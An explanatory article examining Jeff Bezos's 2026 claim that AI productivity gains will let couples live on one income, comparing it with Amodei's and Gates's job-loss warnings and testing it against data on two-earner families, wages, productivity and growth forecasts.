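# Could AI let families live on one paycheck? Bezos's prediction and the warnings of Amodei and Gates

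## What did Bezos predict, and what did Amodei and Gates say?

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, expects artificial intelligence (AI) to raise output so far that an American couple will be able to live on one income. He also expects employers to run short of workers as a result. In contrast, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of unemployment on a scale that the United States has rarely seen since the 1930s. Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, has warned that many jobs will disappear for good. The disagreement bears most directly on couples in which both partners do paid work. If AI lets one person do the work of two, one partner might be able to stop working, or might lose their job.

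The business magazine Fortune presented the three men's views together in an article on November 12, 2026, but the men were not responding to one another in it. Bezos had made his forecast in parts between May and October, and the two warnings date from May 2025 and August 2026.

### Bezos's statements, May to October 2026

On May 20, Bezos gave an interview to Andrew Ross Sorkin of the business channel CNBC. Sorkin mentioned that students had booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whenever he brought up AI in a graduation speech. Bezos answered that people feared for their jobs because "smart people" kept telling them to, and that the smart people were wrong. In the transcript (CNBC, 2026), he compares a software engineer to someone who has been digging out a basement with a shovel and is about to get a bulldozer. He said the increased output would let people afford more, and that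 in many two-income couples one partner "is going to drop out of the workforce." He expected this to cause a labor shortage, in which employers cannot fill jobs at the pay they offer. He also said food and housing construction would get cheaper.

Sorkin then asked whether the transition would have downsides. Bezos talked about building permits, which he thinks AI could approve or refuse in ten seconds. He may only have been finishing his thought about housing, but he never came back to the question. Amodei and Gates worry about those downsides.

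Bezos returned to CNBC on June 11 with Vik Bajaj, his partner in an AI company called Project Prometheus, and worded his prediction more mildly. In CNBC's transcript, *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), he says that "perhaps" one of two earners will decide to leave the job market, and that some people who now work overtime will give it up. The interviewer, David Faber, asked whether the rewards would really be shared in that way. Bezos said that they "can't help but be shared", and offered the plow, penicillin and the iPhone as proof. These examples show that inventions reach many users, but not that the people who work with them earn more.

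That same month Bezos came the closest he has to a numerical prediction. According to Entrepreneur's *Jeff Bezos Isn’t Worried About AI Taking Jobs*, he told The Wall Street Journal that even if a given task needs only a tenth of the workers, AI will create far more than ten times as many new opportunities. If ten people can do the work of a hundred, a tenfold increase in work would employ roughly the same hundred people, and a larger increase would leave employers short of workers.

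On June 17, at the VivaTech technology conference in Paris, Bezos said that AI would create a labor shortage. Gioino (2026), in *AI is going to create a labor shortage*, reported his reason, which was that people have "endless" things they want to do and AI will remove the barriers. The Washington Examiner's *Bezos says AI will create labor shortages, not unemployment* (2026) connected the remark to his earlier point about partners who leave work. These are separate arguments for the same conclusion. In May he argued that employers would run short of workers because fewer people would want a job, and in Paris he argued that they would run short because there would be more for everyone to do. Both could be true, but a person could accept one and doubt the other.

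Bezos gave the version that made headlines in an autumn interview with Bret Baier of Fox News, again on the Blue Origin factory floor. The network's own account, *Jeff Bezos reveals his vision for America's next frontier* (Price, 2026), published on October 7, summed up the forecast as families working less. *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households* (Fore, 2026) quotes him most fully. Bezos said some people will be able to support a family on three days' work a week. He said of couples, "You're not going to need to have a two-earner household." Those who want two incomes can keep them, and in other couples one partner "might drop out". He also expects hiring to be difficult.

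Between May and October, Bezos went from saying that one partner will leave work to saying that one might, but he now states firmly that families will not *need* the second income. That could come true with hardly anyone leaving work, if most couples preferred to keep both jobs and spend the money. The labor shortage would then have to come from somewhere else, presumably from the endless wants described in the Paris speech.

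Bezos gave no date or figures for any of this in the May interview. He did not say how much output would have to grow or how many people would stop working. In June he spoke of significant progress within about ten years, but Faber had asked him when the tools that Prometheus is building would show results, and he did not mention one-income families in his answer. The only figure in the October remarks that Fore quotes is the three-day week.

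### The two warnings

The November date applies only to Fortune's article. *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck* (Murray-Sterzel, 2026) begins with the critics who dismissed the first iPhone in 2007, including Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, and presents Bezos as betting that the skeptics are wrong again. It then cites statements that Amodei and Gates made before Bezos spoke with Baier.

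According to Murray-Sterzel, Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI might wipe out about half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and that unemployment could rise to between 10% and 20%. In an August 26 essay on his website, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) wrote that many jobs will disappear forever and that even in the best case the transition will be among the most turbulent periods in human history.

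Amodei could not have been replying to Bezos's first CNBC interview, because he spoke a full year before it. Gates wrote after Bezos's statements of May and June, but the reasons he gave for speaking up did not concern Bezos. In a New York Times interview, which appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that AI had improved far beyond his expectations and that the industry was ignoring milestones it had once promised to treat with caution. Bezos's remark in May about smart people who are wrong was aimed at warnings like Amodei's, though he did not name Amodei.

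Amodei's figures date from the spring of 2025 and are best read as what he thought possible then. In June 2026, Gioino reported in Fortune that Amodei and Sam Altman of the rival company OpenAI had since walked back their earlier predictions. Fortune's November article repeats Amodei's 2025 figures without mentioning this.

Gates and Bezos can both imagine a country that works much less. Murray-Sterzel notes that Gates has floated a two-day workweek, which is shorter than anything Bezos has proposed. They disagree about whether people will get there by choice and how bad the years in between will be. Because Bezos names no year, his forecast and Amodei's could in principle both come true, with mass unemployment by 2030 and the comfortable one-income family some decades later. Bezos plainly does not expect that sequence.

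### What each man has at stake

All three have money or a reputation tied up in technology, and Bezos has the most direct interest in AI being welcomed. He is executive chairman of Amazon, which plans to spend more than $200 billion this year on capital projects, mostly data centers, and has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025. He told CNBC in May that he routinely sells Amazon shares to fund Blue Origin and Prometheus. Blue Origin wants to build data centers in space, and its latest funding round was a reported $10 billion at a valuation of $140 billion, according to Fore. Prometheus, where Bezos is co-chief executive and now spends most of his time, makes AI tools for engineers who design physical things such as jet engines. It was raising $12 billion in June at a valuation of roughly $41 billion, and Bezos invested his own money in both of its funding rounds. Strict rules on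 AI would hurt these businesses, and when Bezos forecast cheaper goods in May, he did so on the condition that government not "hamstring" the technology with early regulation.

Amodei has a stake in Anthropic, which he co-founded and which sells Claude to businesses, but it is harder to say how that interest affects what he says. A forecast that AI will soon do half of all junior office work also promotes the product. But his warnings may work against his commercial interest. Gates told GeekWire that people inside AI companies who admit to the downsides hear from colleagues that they are hurting the industry's image while it tries to raise trillions of dollars. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Amodei's warnings have put him at odds with the White House, the Pentagon and much of his own industry.

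Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, which is now competing to sell AI to corporate customers. At the start of the essay, he describes his working life as two jobs, working at Microsoft and then giving away the wealth that came from it. He left the company's board in 2020. The trust that finances his foundation sold its last 7.7 million Microsoft shares, worth about $3.2 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise*. That sale did not include any shares Gates owns personally. In the New York Times interview, he conceded that his wealth and his record as an aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger, but argued that he no longer has a company's profits to think about.

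None of this makes any of them wrong. Bezos's prediction contains several distinct claims, and examining each one is a better way to settle the matter than deciding which of the three men to trust.

### The claims inside the prediction

The first claim is that pay will go further, and it rests on productivity, which economists define as output per hour of work. A crew that needs forty hours to dig a basement with shovels and four hours with a bulldozer has become ten times as productive. Bezos told Baier that a family living on three days' work is "what productivity in the economy means", but that is not quite right, because the definition doesn't cover who benefits. The crew might earn more for each basement, the customer might pay less, or the owner of the bulldozer might keep the difference. As Murray-Sterzel points out, the gains shorten hours or let a family live on one income only if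 they reach employees.

A family needs a higher real income, which is income adjusted for changes in prices. A paycheck that grows by 10% buys 10% more if prices stay the same, while an unchanged paycheck buys about 11% more if prices fall by 10%. Bezos relies mostly on falling prices; in June he spoke of the basket of goods that people can afford on less money. He has said much less about wages, though employers who cannot find staff would presumably have to raise them.

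Bezos thinks that some people will take the gains as free time, and in a couple the one who stops working is likely to be the second earner, the partner who earns less. This matters for the statistics because the labor force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one. Someone who loses a job and looks for another is unemployed and still in the labor force, but someone who quits to stay at home with the children and is not looking for work has left it and does not count as unemployed.

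In a town with a labor force of 100 people, all employed, unemployment would rise to 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, if ten lost their jobs to software and looked for new ones. If ten second earners instead resigned because their families could manage without the money, the labor force would shrink to 90 and unemployment would be zero, though 90 people would be working in both cases. A shrinking labor force would not be enough to prove Bezos right, because people who lose their jobs, search for months and give up also leave the labor force. One would also want to see vacancies staying open and pay rising.

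Those are the signs of his last claim, that employers will have to compete for workers. This claim does not follow automatically from the other two. Suppose the ten second earners have quit and ninety workers remain. If the town's employers still want a hundred, they will bid against each other to fill the ten empty posts. But if AI now lets them manage with eighty, ten of the remaining ninety are out of work and unemployment is 11%, even though every family that gave up a paycheck did so by choice. Bezos would answer that people never run out of things they want done, so employers will keep wanting a hundred workers or more.

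## Why do most couples with children now have two earners?

If one paycheck became the norm again, it would reverse a shift that took about fifty years, as Murray-Sterzel noted in Fortune. The figures come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling and research organization. *For Working Parents, the Boundary Between Work and Family Is Often Blurred* (Minkin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used census data to compare how couples with children under 18 divided paid work in 1975 and 2025.

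| Work arrangement | 1975 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents full-time | 31% | 52% |
| Father full-time, mother part-time | 18% | 15% |
| Father full-time, mother not employed | 42% | 23% |
| Any other arrangement | 9% | 10% |

The share of couples in which both parents work full time was 46% in 2015 and has continued to rise. Nearly all of the growth since 1975 matches the decline in families where the mother had no job. Part-time work among mothers has changed little.

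In 1975, 49% of couples with children had a father who worked full-time and a mother with some kind of job, already more than the 42% in which the father worked full-time and the mother had no job. By 2025, those shares were 67% and 23%.

The figures cover only different-sex couples with a child at home. The most important group they leave out is single parents. About 14% of working parents have no spouse or partner, and Bezos's forecast that one of two earners might drop out does not apply to them because they already live on one paycheck. The figures from before 2010 include only married couples, while later ones also include unmarried couples who live together, so the comparison over time is slightly uneven. Full-time means 35 hours a week or more, so two parents with 35-hour jobs count the same as two with 60-hour jobs.

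### Careers that women wanted

Claudia Goldin, a Harvard economist who won the 2023 Nobel prize for research on women's work, attributes much of the change to women's changing expectations for their own lives. In a 2006 lecture, *The Quiet Revolution That Transformed Women's Employment, Education, and Family*, Goldin argued that earlier generations of married women mostly took jobs to add to the household's income, often only once their children were at school. Women who grew up from the late 1960s onward began to plan for careers. At the end of the 1960s, about a third of young women in a national survey expected to be working at 35, and by around 1980 about four in five did.

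This mattered because long training is worthwhile only if a long career follows. A woman who expects to work for thirty years has a reason to spend three years in law school. Women made up about a tenth of first-year law students in 1970 and more than a third by 1980.

Goldin and a Harvard colleague, Lawrence Katz, traced part of this to the contraceptive pill. Around 1970, states changed their laws at different times to let young unmarried women get the pill without a parent's consent, so the two economists could compare women who had early access with women of similar age who did not. Those with early access tended to marry later, and more of them entered the professions. The pill made it less risky to begin a long degree and let couples delay marriage without abstaining from sex.

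The Pew figures fit this account well. Among mothers who live with a male partner, 69% of those with a postgraduate degree are in couples where both work full-time, compared with 56% of those with a bachelor's degree and 43% of those without a bachelor's degree. Since 2000, the share has risen by ten percentage points among mothers with a postgraduate degree and fallen by three among those without a bachelor's degree. In the latter group, the share of mothers who are at home while their partner works full-time rose from 25% to 30%.

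If mothers worked mainly out of need, one would expect roughly the opposite pattern, since mothers with less education tend to have partners who earn less. But the pattern doesn't rule out need. A mother whose wage would barely cover daycare may stay at home because the family cannot afford for her to work.

The history also differs by race. Among Black mothers with partners, 64% were in couples with two full-time jobs in 2000 and 60% were in 2025, so living on one paycheck would not return many Black families to a recent way of life. Hispanic mothers with partners are the least likely to be in such couples, at 44%, and about a third of them have no job while their partner works full-time.

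### The two-income trap

Elizabeth Warren and Amelia Warren Tyagi argued in *The Two-Income Trap* (2004) that mothers were going to work because a middle-class life had come to cost more than one paycheck could cover. Warren, now a senator, was then a bankruptcy scholar at Harvard, and Tyagi, her daughter, is a former management consultant.

They mainly blamed the cost of housing near good schools. According to a summary by the journalist Jeff Madrick, quoted by the economics site Econlib (2003), a typical family of four's spending on such a house rose about 70% after inflation. Suppose a hundred families want the fifty houses near a good school. While every family has one paycheck, the fifty with the best-paid fathers get them. Then some mothers take jobs and their families outbid the others, who now need a second paycheck to compete. In the end, nearly all the mothers work and the houses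 cost more, but still only fifty families get one.

The book illustrates the result with two typical families, one from the 1970s and one from the 2000s. *The Two-Income Tax Trap* (2008), a reprint of an article by the law professor Todd Zywicki, lists the figures, all adjusted for inflation. In the 1970s the father earned $38,700. After taxes, the mortgage, the car and health insurance, the family had $17,834 left for everything else, or 46% of his pay. The later couple earned $67,800 between them, which is 75% more. But by Harvard Law School's account of the book, they had only 25% left after their fixed costs. That comes to about $17,000, so a whole extra job had left the family slightly worse off. (The book's abstract says that the later family has 25% *less* to spend, but on these figures the drop is about 5%.)

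Zywicki objected that the book blamed the wrong expense. *Zywicki on the Two-Income Trap Hypothesis* (Wright, 2007) reports his finding that the biggest difference between the two families was their tax burden, not their mortgage. The comparison assumes that taxes took 24% of the first family's income and 33% of the second's. At those rates the tax bill grew by about $13,000 a year, while a 70% rise in the mortgage adds less than $4,000.

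Readers of Econlib (2007) then questioned the tax rates. They could find no source for either rate in the book or in Zywicki's article, and one estimated that deductions and credits would bring the later family's income tax, excluding payroll taxes, below 15%. Blog comments are weak evidence, but the complaint matters because the book's most striking result depends on the tax rate. At any rate below about 32%, the later family would have had more left over than the family of the 1970s, and at 24% it would have had over $5,000 more.

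The example also has a problem as an explanation of why mothers work. The family pays for childcare and most of the extra tax because she works, so those costs cannot be the reason she took a job. The larger mortgage could be. If the later family had lived on the earlier father's $38,700, with the earlier family's tax, car and insurance costs but the more expensive house, it would have had about $14,000 left, a fifth less than in the 1970s. That would have put real pressure on the mother to work, but much less than the headline comparison suggests.

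The "trap" in the title is that a couple whose bills take up both paychecks has no reserve when something goes wrong. In a one-earner family, the mother could look for work if the father lost his job. A two-earner couple already has both parents working, and it has two jobs to lose. Warren and Tyagi used this to help explain the rise in bankruptcies, and this argument does not depend on the disputed tax rates. It also means that the families Bezos hopes will no longer need a second paycheck would struggle to pay their bills if Amodei's forecast came true and one of their two jobs disappeared.

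### Fifty years of rising productivity

American workers became far more productive over the same period. *America's Dynamic Workforce* (Department of Labor, 2008) reports that output per hour doubled between 1970 and 2007. Combined with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth rates for the other years, this implies that output per hour in 2025 was about 2.4 times its 1975 level. These figures cover businesses outside farming, which account for about three-quarters of the economy.

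The share of couples with two full-time jobs rose by 21 percentage points, even though an hour's work in 2025 produced more than two hours' work did in 1975. One parent could on average produce more than two parents used to, which on the simplest version of Bezos's argument should have been enough for a family to live on one paycheck. Higher productivity alone therefore does not bring back the single paycheck. Either the gains did not reach ordinary workers, or they did and families used the money for something other than time at home.

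There is good evidence that much of the productivity gain did not reach workers' pay. *The Productivity–Pay Gap*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a labor-leaning think tank, tracks the hourly wages and benefits of workers who are not managers, who make up roughly 80% of the private workforce. After inflation, their pay rose by 36% between 1975 and 2025, while productivity rose by 94%. EPI's productivity figure is lower than the one above because it covers the whole economy, subtracts the wear on buildings and machines, and adjusts for prices differently.

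The first twenty years were the worst for typical hourly pay, which grew by less than half a percent in total from 1975 to 1995, while productivity grew by 20%. Families that wanted a higher income in those years usually had to work more hours, and the mother was often the parent who could add them.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reached a very different conclusion in an older analysis. *Workers’ Compensation* found that average pay had risen by 78% since 1973 and productivity by 81%. Much of the disagreement comes from which workers each group counts. Heritage averages over all employees, including the best-paid, whose earnings have grown fastest, so EPI's figure is the better guide to an ordinary family's pay. But Heritage's numbers don't support Bezos's prediction either. If average pay really grew that much, many couples could have given up their second paycheck,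 but they kept both.

Earlier history supports the same conclusion. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2011), productivity grew by 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 and real hourly pay by 2.6%, so workers received nearly the full benefit. No period since has been as favorable to single-earner families. Yet married women kept moving into paid work throughout this period, and according to Goldin, many were older women whose children had started school.

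Typical hourly pay on EPI's measure rose by about 11% between 2015 and 2025, while the share of couples with two full-time jobs rose by six percentage points. This is some evidence against the idea that better pay leads second earners to stop working. Higher pay makes time off easier to afford, but it also increases the pay lost for each hour off. Remote work and more expensive housing may also have contributed to the rise in two-job couples, so this decade alone can't establish the effect of higher pay.

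### Did families choose this?

A defender of Bezos might say that these families could have lived as people did in 1975, on one paycheck, but chose bigger houses, second cars and two careers.

If a typical hour of work buys about a third more than it did in 1975, a family content with the living standard of a one-earner household in 1975 should be able to afford it on one full-time job today, with money left over. But EPI's figure covers men and women together, and women's pay grew faster than men's. The typical father's paycheck therefore gained less than a third, which leaves a smaller margin for a family living on his pay.

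Tyagi rejected the idea that families had simply become extravagant. She told Wharton Magazine that the average family spent less on clothing than in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because clothes have become much cheaper and a family can spend less on them and still own more. Competition for houses is a stronger argument. A couple that gives up its second paycheck today cannot live as a one-income couple did in 1975, because it has to bid for a house against couples with two incomes and may end up in a district with worse schools. Each family still chooses whether to have two earners, but other families' choices have made it more expensive for a parent to stay at home.

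That is a bigger problem for Bezos's prediction than the claim that families are extravagant. If AI raised everyone's pay, families could again spend part of the increase bidding against one another for the same houses.

The evidence better supports the part of the reply about careers. Mothers with postgraduate degrees are the most likely to be in couples with two full-time jobs, even though they tend to have well-paid partners and could more easily afford to stop working. They often trained for years for their jobs, so cheaper groceries give them little reason to leave.

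### What parents say they would prefer

Surveys suggest that many mothers would like to work less, but that far fewer would like to stop. *More Married Mothers of Young Children Working Full Time* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) draws on a survey of 3,000 women aged 25 to 55. Among married mothers with a child under five, 39% said full-time work was their ideal, 40% preferred part-time work and 20% preferred not to work for pay. In 2024, 56% of such mothers worked full-time. The institute promotes marriage and family life, so it has an interest in this result, but it still found that about four in five of these mothers wanted some paid work.

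An older Gallup poll seems to show something quite different. Time's *Poll: Most Working Mothers Would Rather Stay Home* reported that 54% of employed mothers with children under 18 would prefer to stay at home and look after the house and family, while 40% preferred to work outside the home. Gallup made them choose between the two, so mothers who wanted part-time work had to pick one, and many presumably picked home. The two surveys also cover different groups of mothers, and attitudes may have shifted in the decade between them. But mothers of preschool children would, if anything, be expected to want more time at home than mothers in general, so the missing part-time option is the likelier reason for the gap.

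Most men want to keep working, and most do not want a partner who stops. In 2015, Gallup found that just under 75% of men preferred to work outside the home, and that having children made little difference. *Voter Views on Family, Work, and Caregiving*, Change Research's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, found that 23% of men and 14% of women said they would prefer a partner who puts home and family ahead of a career. More than half of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a partner who balances the two.

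Minkin and colleagues asked working parents how their present arrangement was turning out, though not which arrangement they would choose. Among parents in couples with two full-time jobs, 83% said the arrangement was good for the family's finances and 49% said it was good for the children. Among fathers whose partners had no job, 19% said it was good for the finances and 85% said it was good for the children. The survey covered only parents with jobs, so it left out the mothers at home. Still, the answers look like a trade of money against time, and parents who see it that way might well take more time if money mattered less. Among all parents who work full-time, 60% think they spend too little time with their children.

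Bezos's three-day week comes closer to what mothers say they want than his one-earner household does. Yet only 15% of couples have a full-time father and a part-time mother, a smaller share than in 1975. One reason may be that part-time jobs tend to be worse. In the Pew survey, 37% of parents who work part-time can get health insurance through work, compared with 87% of those who work full-time. Parents who work part-time are also about half as likely to have paid time off and about twice as likely to call their schedule unpredictable. Employers or lawmakers would have to change those terms, because higher productivity alone would not. When the Institute for Family Studies asked college-educated married mothers which policies would help them most, 85% chose flexible work.

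If every married mother of a child under five could work her ideal hours, the share working full-time would fall from about 56% to 39%. These mothers have the strongest reasons to cut back, and many of the roughly 17 in 100 who would leave full-time work would still earn a second, smaller paycheck.

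## How much would pay have to rise for one paycheck to replace two?

For one paycheck to replace two, the first earner's pay has to make up only for what the second job adds after childcare, travel and extra tax. Those costs mostly end when the second job does, so the first earner's pay does not have to double.

Take a couple who earn $70,000 and $50,000, and suppose the second job costs them $20,000 a year. (These are round numbers for the sake of the example, not national averages.) The couple has $120,000 minus $20,000, or $100,000, so one of them would have to earn that much alone:

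Required rise = (both paychecks − cost of the second job) ÷ first paycheck = $100,000 ÷ $70,000 = 1.43

The first earner's real pay would have to rise by 43%. If the paycheck stayed at $70,000, a 30% fall in all prices would have the same effect.

Pay rises compound, so the waiting time involves logarithms:

Years needed = ln(required rise) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth of real pay)

At 2% a year, that is 0.357 ÷ 0.0198, or 18 years.

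Bezos's three-day week would take longer to reach, because earning five days' pay in three days requires hourly pay to rise to 1.67 times today's level (5 ÷ 3). A couple that wanted both changes, with one partner at home and the other working three days, would need 2.38 times today's hourly pay (1.43 × 1.67).

| Yearly growth of real pay | One full-time paycheck replaces two | Three days' pay replaces five | One three-day paycheck replaces two |
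|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 years | 51 years | 87 years |
| 2% | 18 years | 26 years | 44 years |
| 4% | 9 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| 10% | under 4 years | 5 years | 9 years |

The raise needed varies a good deal from couple to couple. If the second earner makes $30,000 and the job still costs $20,000, the first paycheck has to rise only 14%, which takes less than seven years at 2% a year. Two partners who earn $60,000 each, with the same costs, need a rise of 67%. Once the children are at school and the second job costs, say, $8,000, the original couple needs a rise of 60%, which takes almost 24 years. One paycheck would therefore replace two soonest for parents of small children whose second wage is modest. Cheaper childcare would delay this, because the second job would then add more to their income after costs.

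### What the sum leaves out

The table's growth rates for real pay are assumptions. Expecting AI to produce them means also assuming that pay will keep pace with productivity, which it often has not. It also means assuming that all prices will move alike, although a family with a large mortgage gains little from cheaper electronics.

The formula also ignores tax on the first earner's raise. If a fifth of the raise went to tax, pay would have to rise by 54% instead of 43%, which would take nearly 22 years at 2% a year.

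The most important assumption may be that the family is content with today's standard of living. By the time the first earner's pay has grown from $70,000 to $100,000, the second earner's job would pay about $71,000. If the costs of holding that second job had grown at the same rate, a similar couple with two jobs would have about $143,000 to spend, and the one-paycheck couple would have 30% less. A couple that gave up its second paycheck today would also fall 30% behind, so pay growth would let the family keep its current standard of living on one income without narrowing the gap with two-income couples.

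### Productivity and pay today

Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If pay rose at that rate, the couple would wait about 17 years for one paycheck to replace two. The annualized rate for the third quarter alone was 3.6%, but quarterly rates fluctuate.

Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but the same as the average since 1947. So far, productivity growth in the years of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and computer code) looks ordinary by postwar standards.

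Real hourly pay, including benefits, grew more slowly, by 1.0% over the same year. At that rate, it would take 36 years for one paycheck to replace two, and a couple who are 30 today would be 66. Even if pay grew by 2.6% a year, as it did between 1947 and 1973, it would take 14 years.

It is also unclear how much of the current growth comes from AI. Phil Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubts that the growth will last. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he points to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and equipment don't explain. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. For example, a restaurant serves more meals per cook on a busy night without getting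 better at cooking. This measure grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

That is a reason for caution, but the rest of the 2.5% can still be real growth. Total factor productivity leaves out gains from new equipment, and a worker with a better computer does produce more per hour. But executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia also said that AI had made little difference to productivity over the previous three years, according to a March presentation (Bloom, 2026).

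### How forecasters arrive at such different numbers

Bezos is talking about the future, so how much AI will add from here matters more. Bloom (2026), in *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, cites two forecasts that show the range of opinion. Amodei projects economic growth of 10% to 20% a year, while Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects AI to add about 0.5% in total over a decade.

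Low estimates like Acemoglu's usually come from multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI will take on by the saving on that work. If AI takes on 5% of all work, measured by value, within ten years and does it 14% more cheaply, the whole economy saves 14% of 5%. That is 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu used inputs of roughly that size for the estimate he published in 2024. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) explains that he chose such small inputs because he judged that most tasks within AI's reach were of little value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both.

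Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek used the same kind of multiplication in 2023 and got a productivity gain of 18%. They assumed that AI would make people who do mental work 30% more productive, and that such work makes up about 60% of the economy. Spread over ten years, the gain is about 1.7 percentage points a year, more than twenty times Acemoglu's figure. In their most optimistic scenario, they added another point a year of lasting growth.

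Most of the difference comes from the share of work, 60% against 5%. Acemoglu's 5% now looks too low, because AI models have become far more capable since 2024. The 60% may be too high, because it counts all mental work, whether or not employers find a profitable use for AI in it.

Savings of this kind run out once AI has taken over the work, so they cannot keep an economy growing by 10% or 20% a year. Growth that fast needs a feedback loop. If AI can do both research and ordinary production, the extra output pays for more computers, the computers run more AI researchers, and their discoveries raise output again. Karger and colleagues cite theoretical models in which growth keeps accelerating this way.

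The usual objection to predictions of very fast growth is that the slowest parts of the economy limit how fast the whole can grow. If office work makes up a tenth of a restaurant's costs, AI that does it for free would make a meal a tenth cheaper. Even a far better AI couldn't cut the price further until robots could cook and wait tables. So anyone who predicts very fast growth has to expect AI to take over nearly all work, including physical work.

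### The newest forecasts

The official forecast is close to the bottom of the range. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI. But *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that the office expects AI to make output only 1% higher by 2036 than it would otherwise have been. AEI, a conservative think tank, gives the effect on growth as 0.1 percentage points a year. That would shorten the example couple's 18-year wait by about ten months.

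Most private-sector economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, according to the Canadian bank BMO. In 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated the gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries where AI can do the most.

Anthropic's researchers are more optimistic. In November 2025, they estimated that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 points a year, but in early 2026 they lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2. BMO notes that the company has an interest in a high number, but its estimate is still far below the growth that its chief executive, Amodei, projects. This is partly because the researchers estimated what existing models could do once more businesses used them, while Amodei is thinking of much better models.

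The waiting times below assume that real pay would grow 2% a year without AI and that workers receive all of AI's contribution.

| Forecast | Points added per year | One paycheck replaces two | Three days' pay replaces five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 0 | 18 years | 26 years |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | 17 years | 25 years |
| Most private-sector economists | 0.1–0.3 | 16–17 years | 22–25 years |
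| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | 11–15 years | 16–22 years |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.0–1.2 | 11–12 years | 16–17 years |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | 10 years | 14 years |

Under every forecast in the table, the couple would wait until at least the mid-2030s. The wait depends as much on the 2% assumption as on the AI forecast. If real pay kept growing at its recent rate of 1.0% and AI added 0.1 percentage points, the wait would be more than 30 years.

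### What if AI improves very quickly?

The figures in the table are mostly for AI that helps businesses work much as they do now. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen if AI did much more. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, people with a strong forecasting record, and members of the public. In their rapid-progress scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

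The median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030 overall, and by 3.3% in the rapid scenario. The AI specialists' median for the rapid scenario was 3.7%, rising to 5.3% by the late 2040s, still well below 10%.

Output per worker would grow faster than those totals, because the economists also expected fewer people to be working. In the rapid scenario, they thought the share of adults in the labor force would fall from 62.6% to about 59% by 2030. If the population grows by 0.3% a year, as the Congressional Budget Office projects, output per worker would then rise by roughly 4% a year. If pay rose as fast, one paycheck could replace two in about nine years. Under their overall forecast, the same calculation gives growth of about 2.7% a year, and it would take 13 years.

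*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the economists' reasons for expecting machines that outperform people at most tasks to add so little to growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centers take years to build, and an aging population and trade wars could cancel out some of the gains.

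These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they are weaker evidence about how fast the economy will grow afterward. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance before the models of the past nine months came out. A higher probability might not change their overall forecast much, though, because Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

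If Amodei is right about growth and pay keeps up with it, the couple could live on one paycheck in two to four years. Bezos's prediction would then come true sooner than under any of the other growth forecasts. But Amodei also warned of 10% to 20% unemployment, which can accompany rapid growth. Karger and colleagues describe a model of Korinek's in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless the government redistributes the gains. In that economy, output per hour would rise 43% in little more than two years, but the first earner's pay might never rise that much.

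## Would AI make housing, childcare and health care cheaper?

Bezos relies more on falling prices than on rising pay. According to CNBC's transcript of the May 2026 interview, he said, "I predict we'll actually have deflation of certain core", then broke off to add the condition that we "let this technology play out" and do not regulate it too early.

Deflation normally means a fall in the general level of prices, but Bezos's phrase "certain core" sounds like the start of a narrower claim about some basic goods. Gizmodo's *Jeff Bezos Tells Workers to 'Be So Happy'* quoted him without those words, which makes the forecast sound broader. He also promised cheaper housing *construction*, but a family pays for land and a loan too. His condition makes the forecast hard to test because he did not say how early is too early for rules. If prices failed to fall, he could blame whatever rules were in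 force.

### Deflation and mortgages

A 43% raise and a 30% fall in prices are worth the same to a family with no debts, but the raise is better for a family with a mortgage.

The couple in the earlier example needed $100,000 a year to keep their standard of living, and the first earner made $70,000. Suppose $21,000 of their spending goes on a fixed-rate mortgage. If the first paycheck rises to $100,000, it covers everything. If prices fall by 30% instead, the other $79,000 of spending falls to $55,300, but the mortgage payment stays at $21,000. The family then needs $76,300 and is $6,300 short. Other prices would have to fall by 38% to close the gap. The couple could refinance if interest rates dropped, but they would still owe the same amount, and their house might be worth less.

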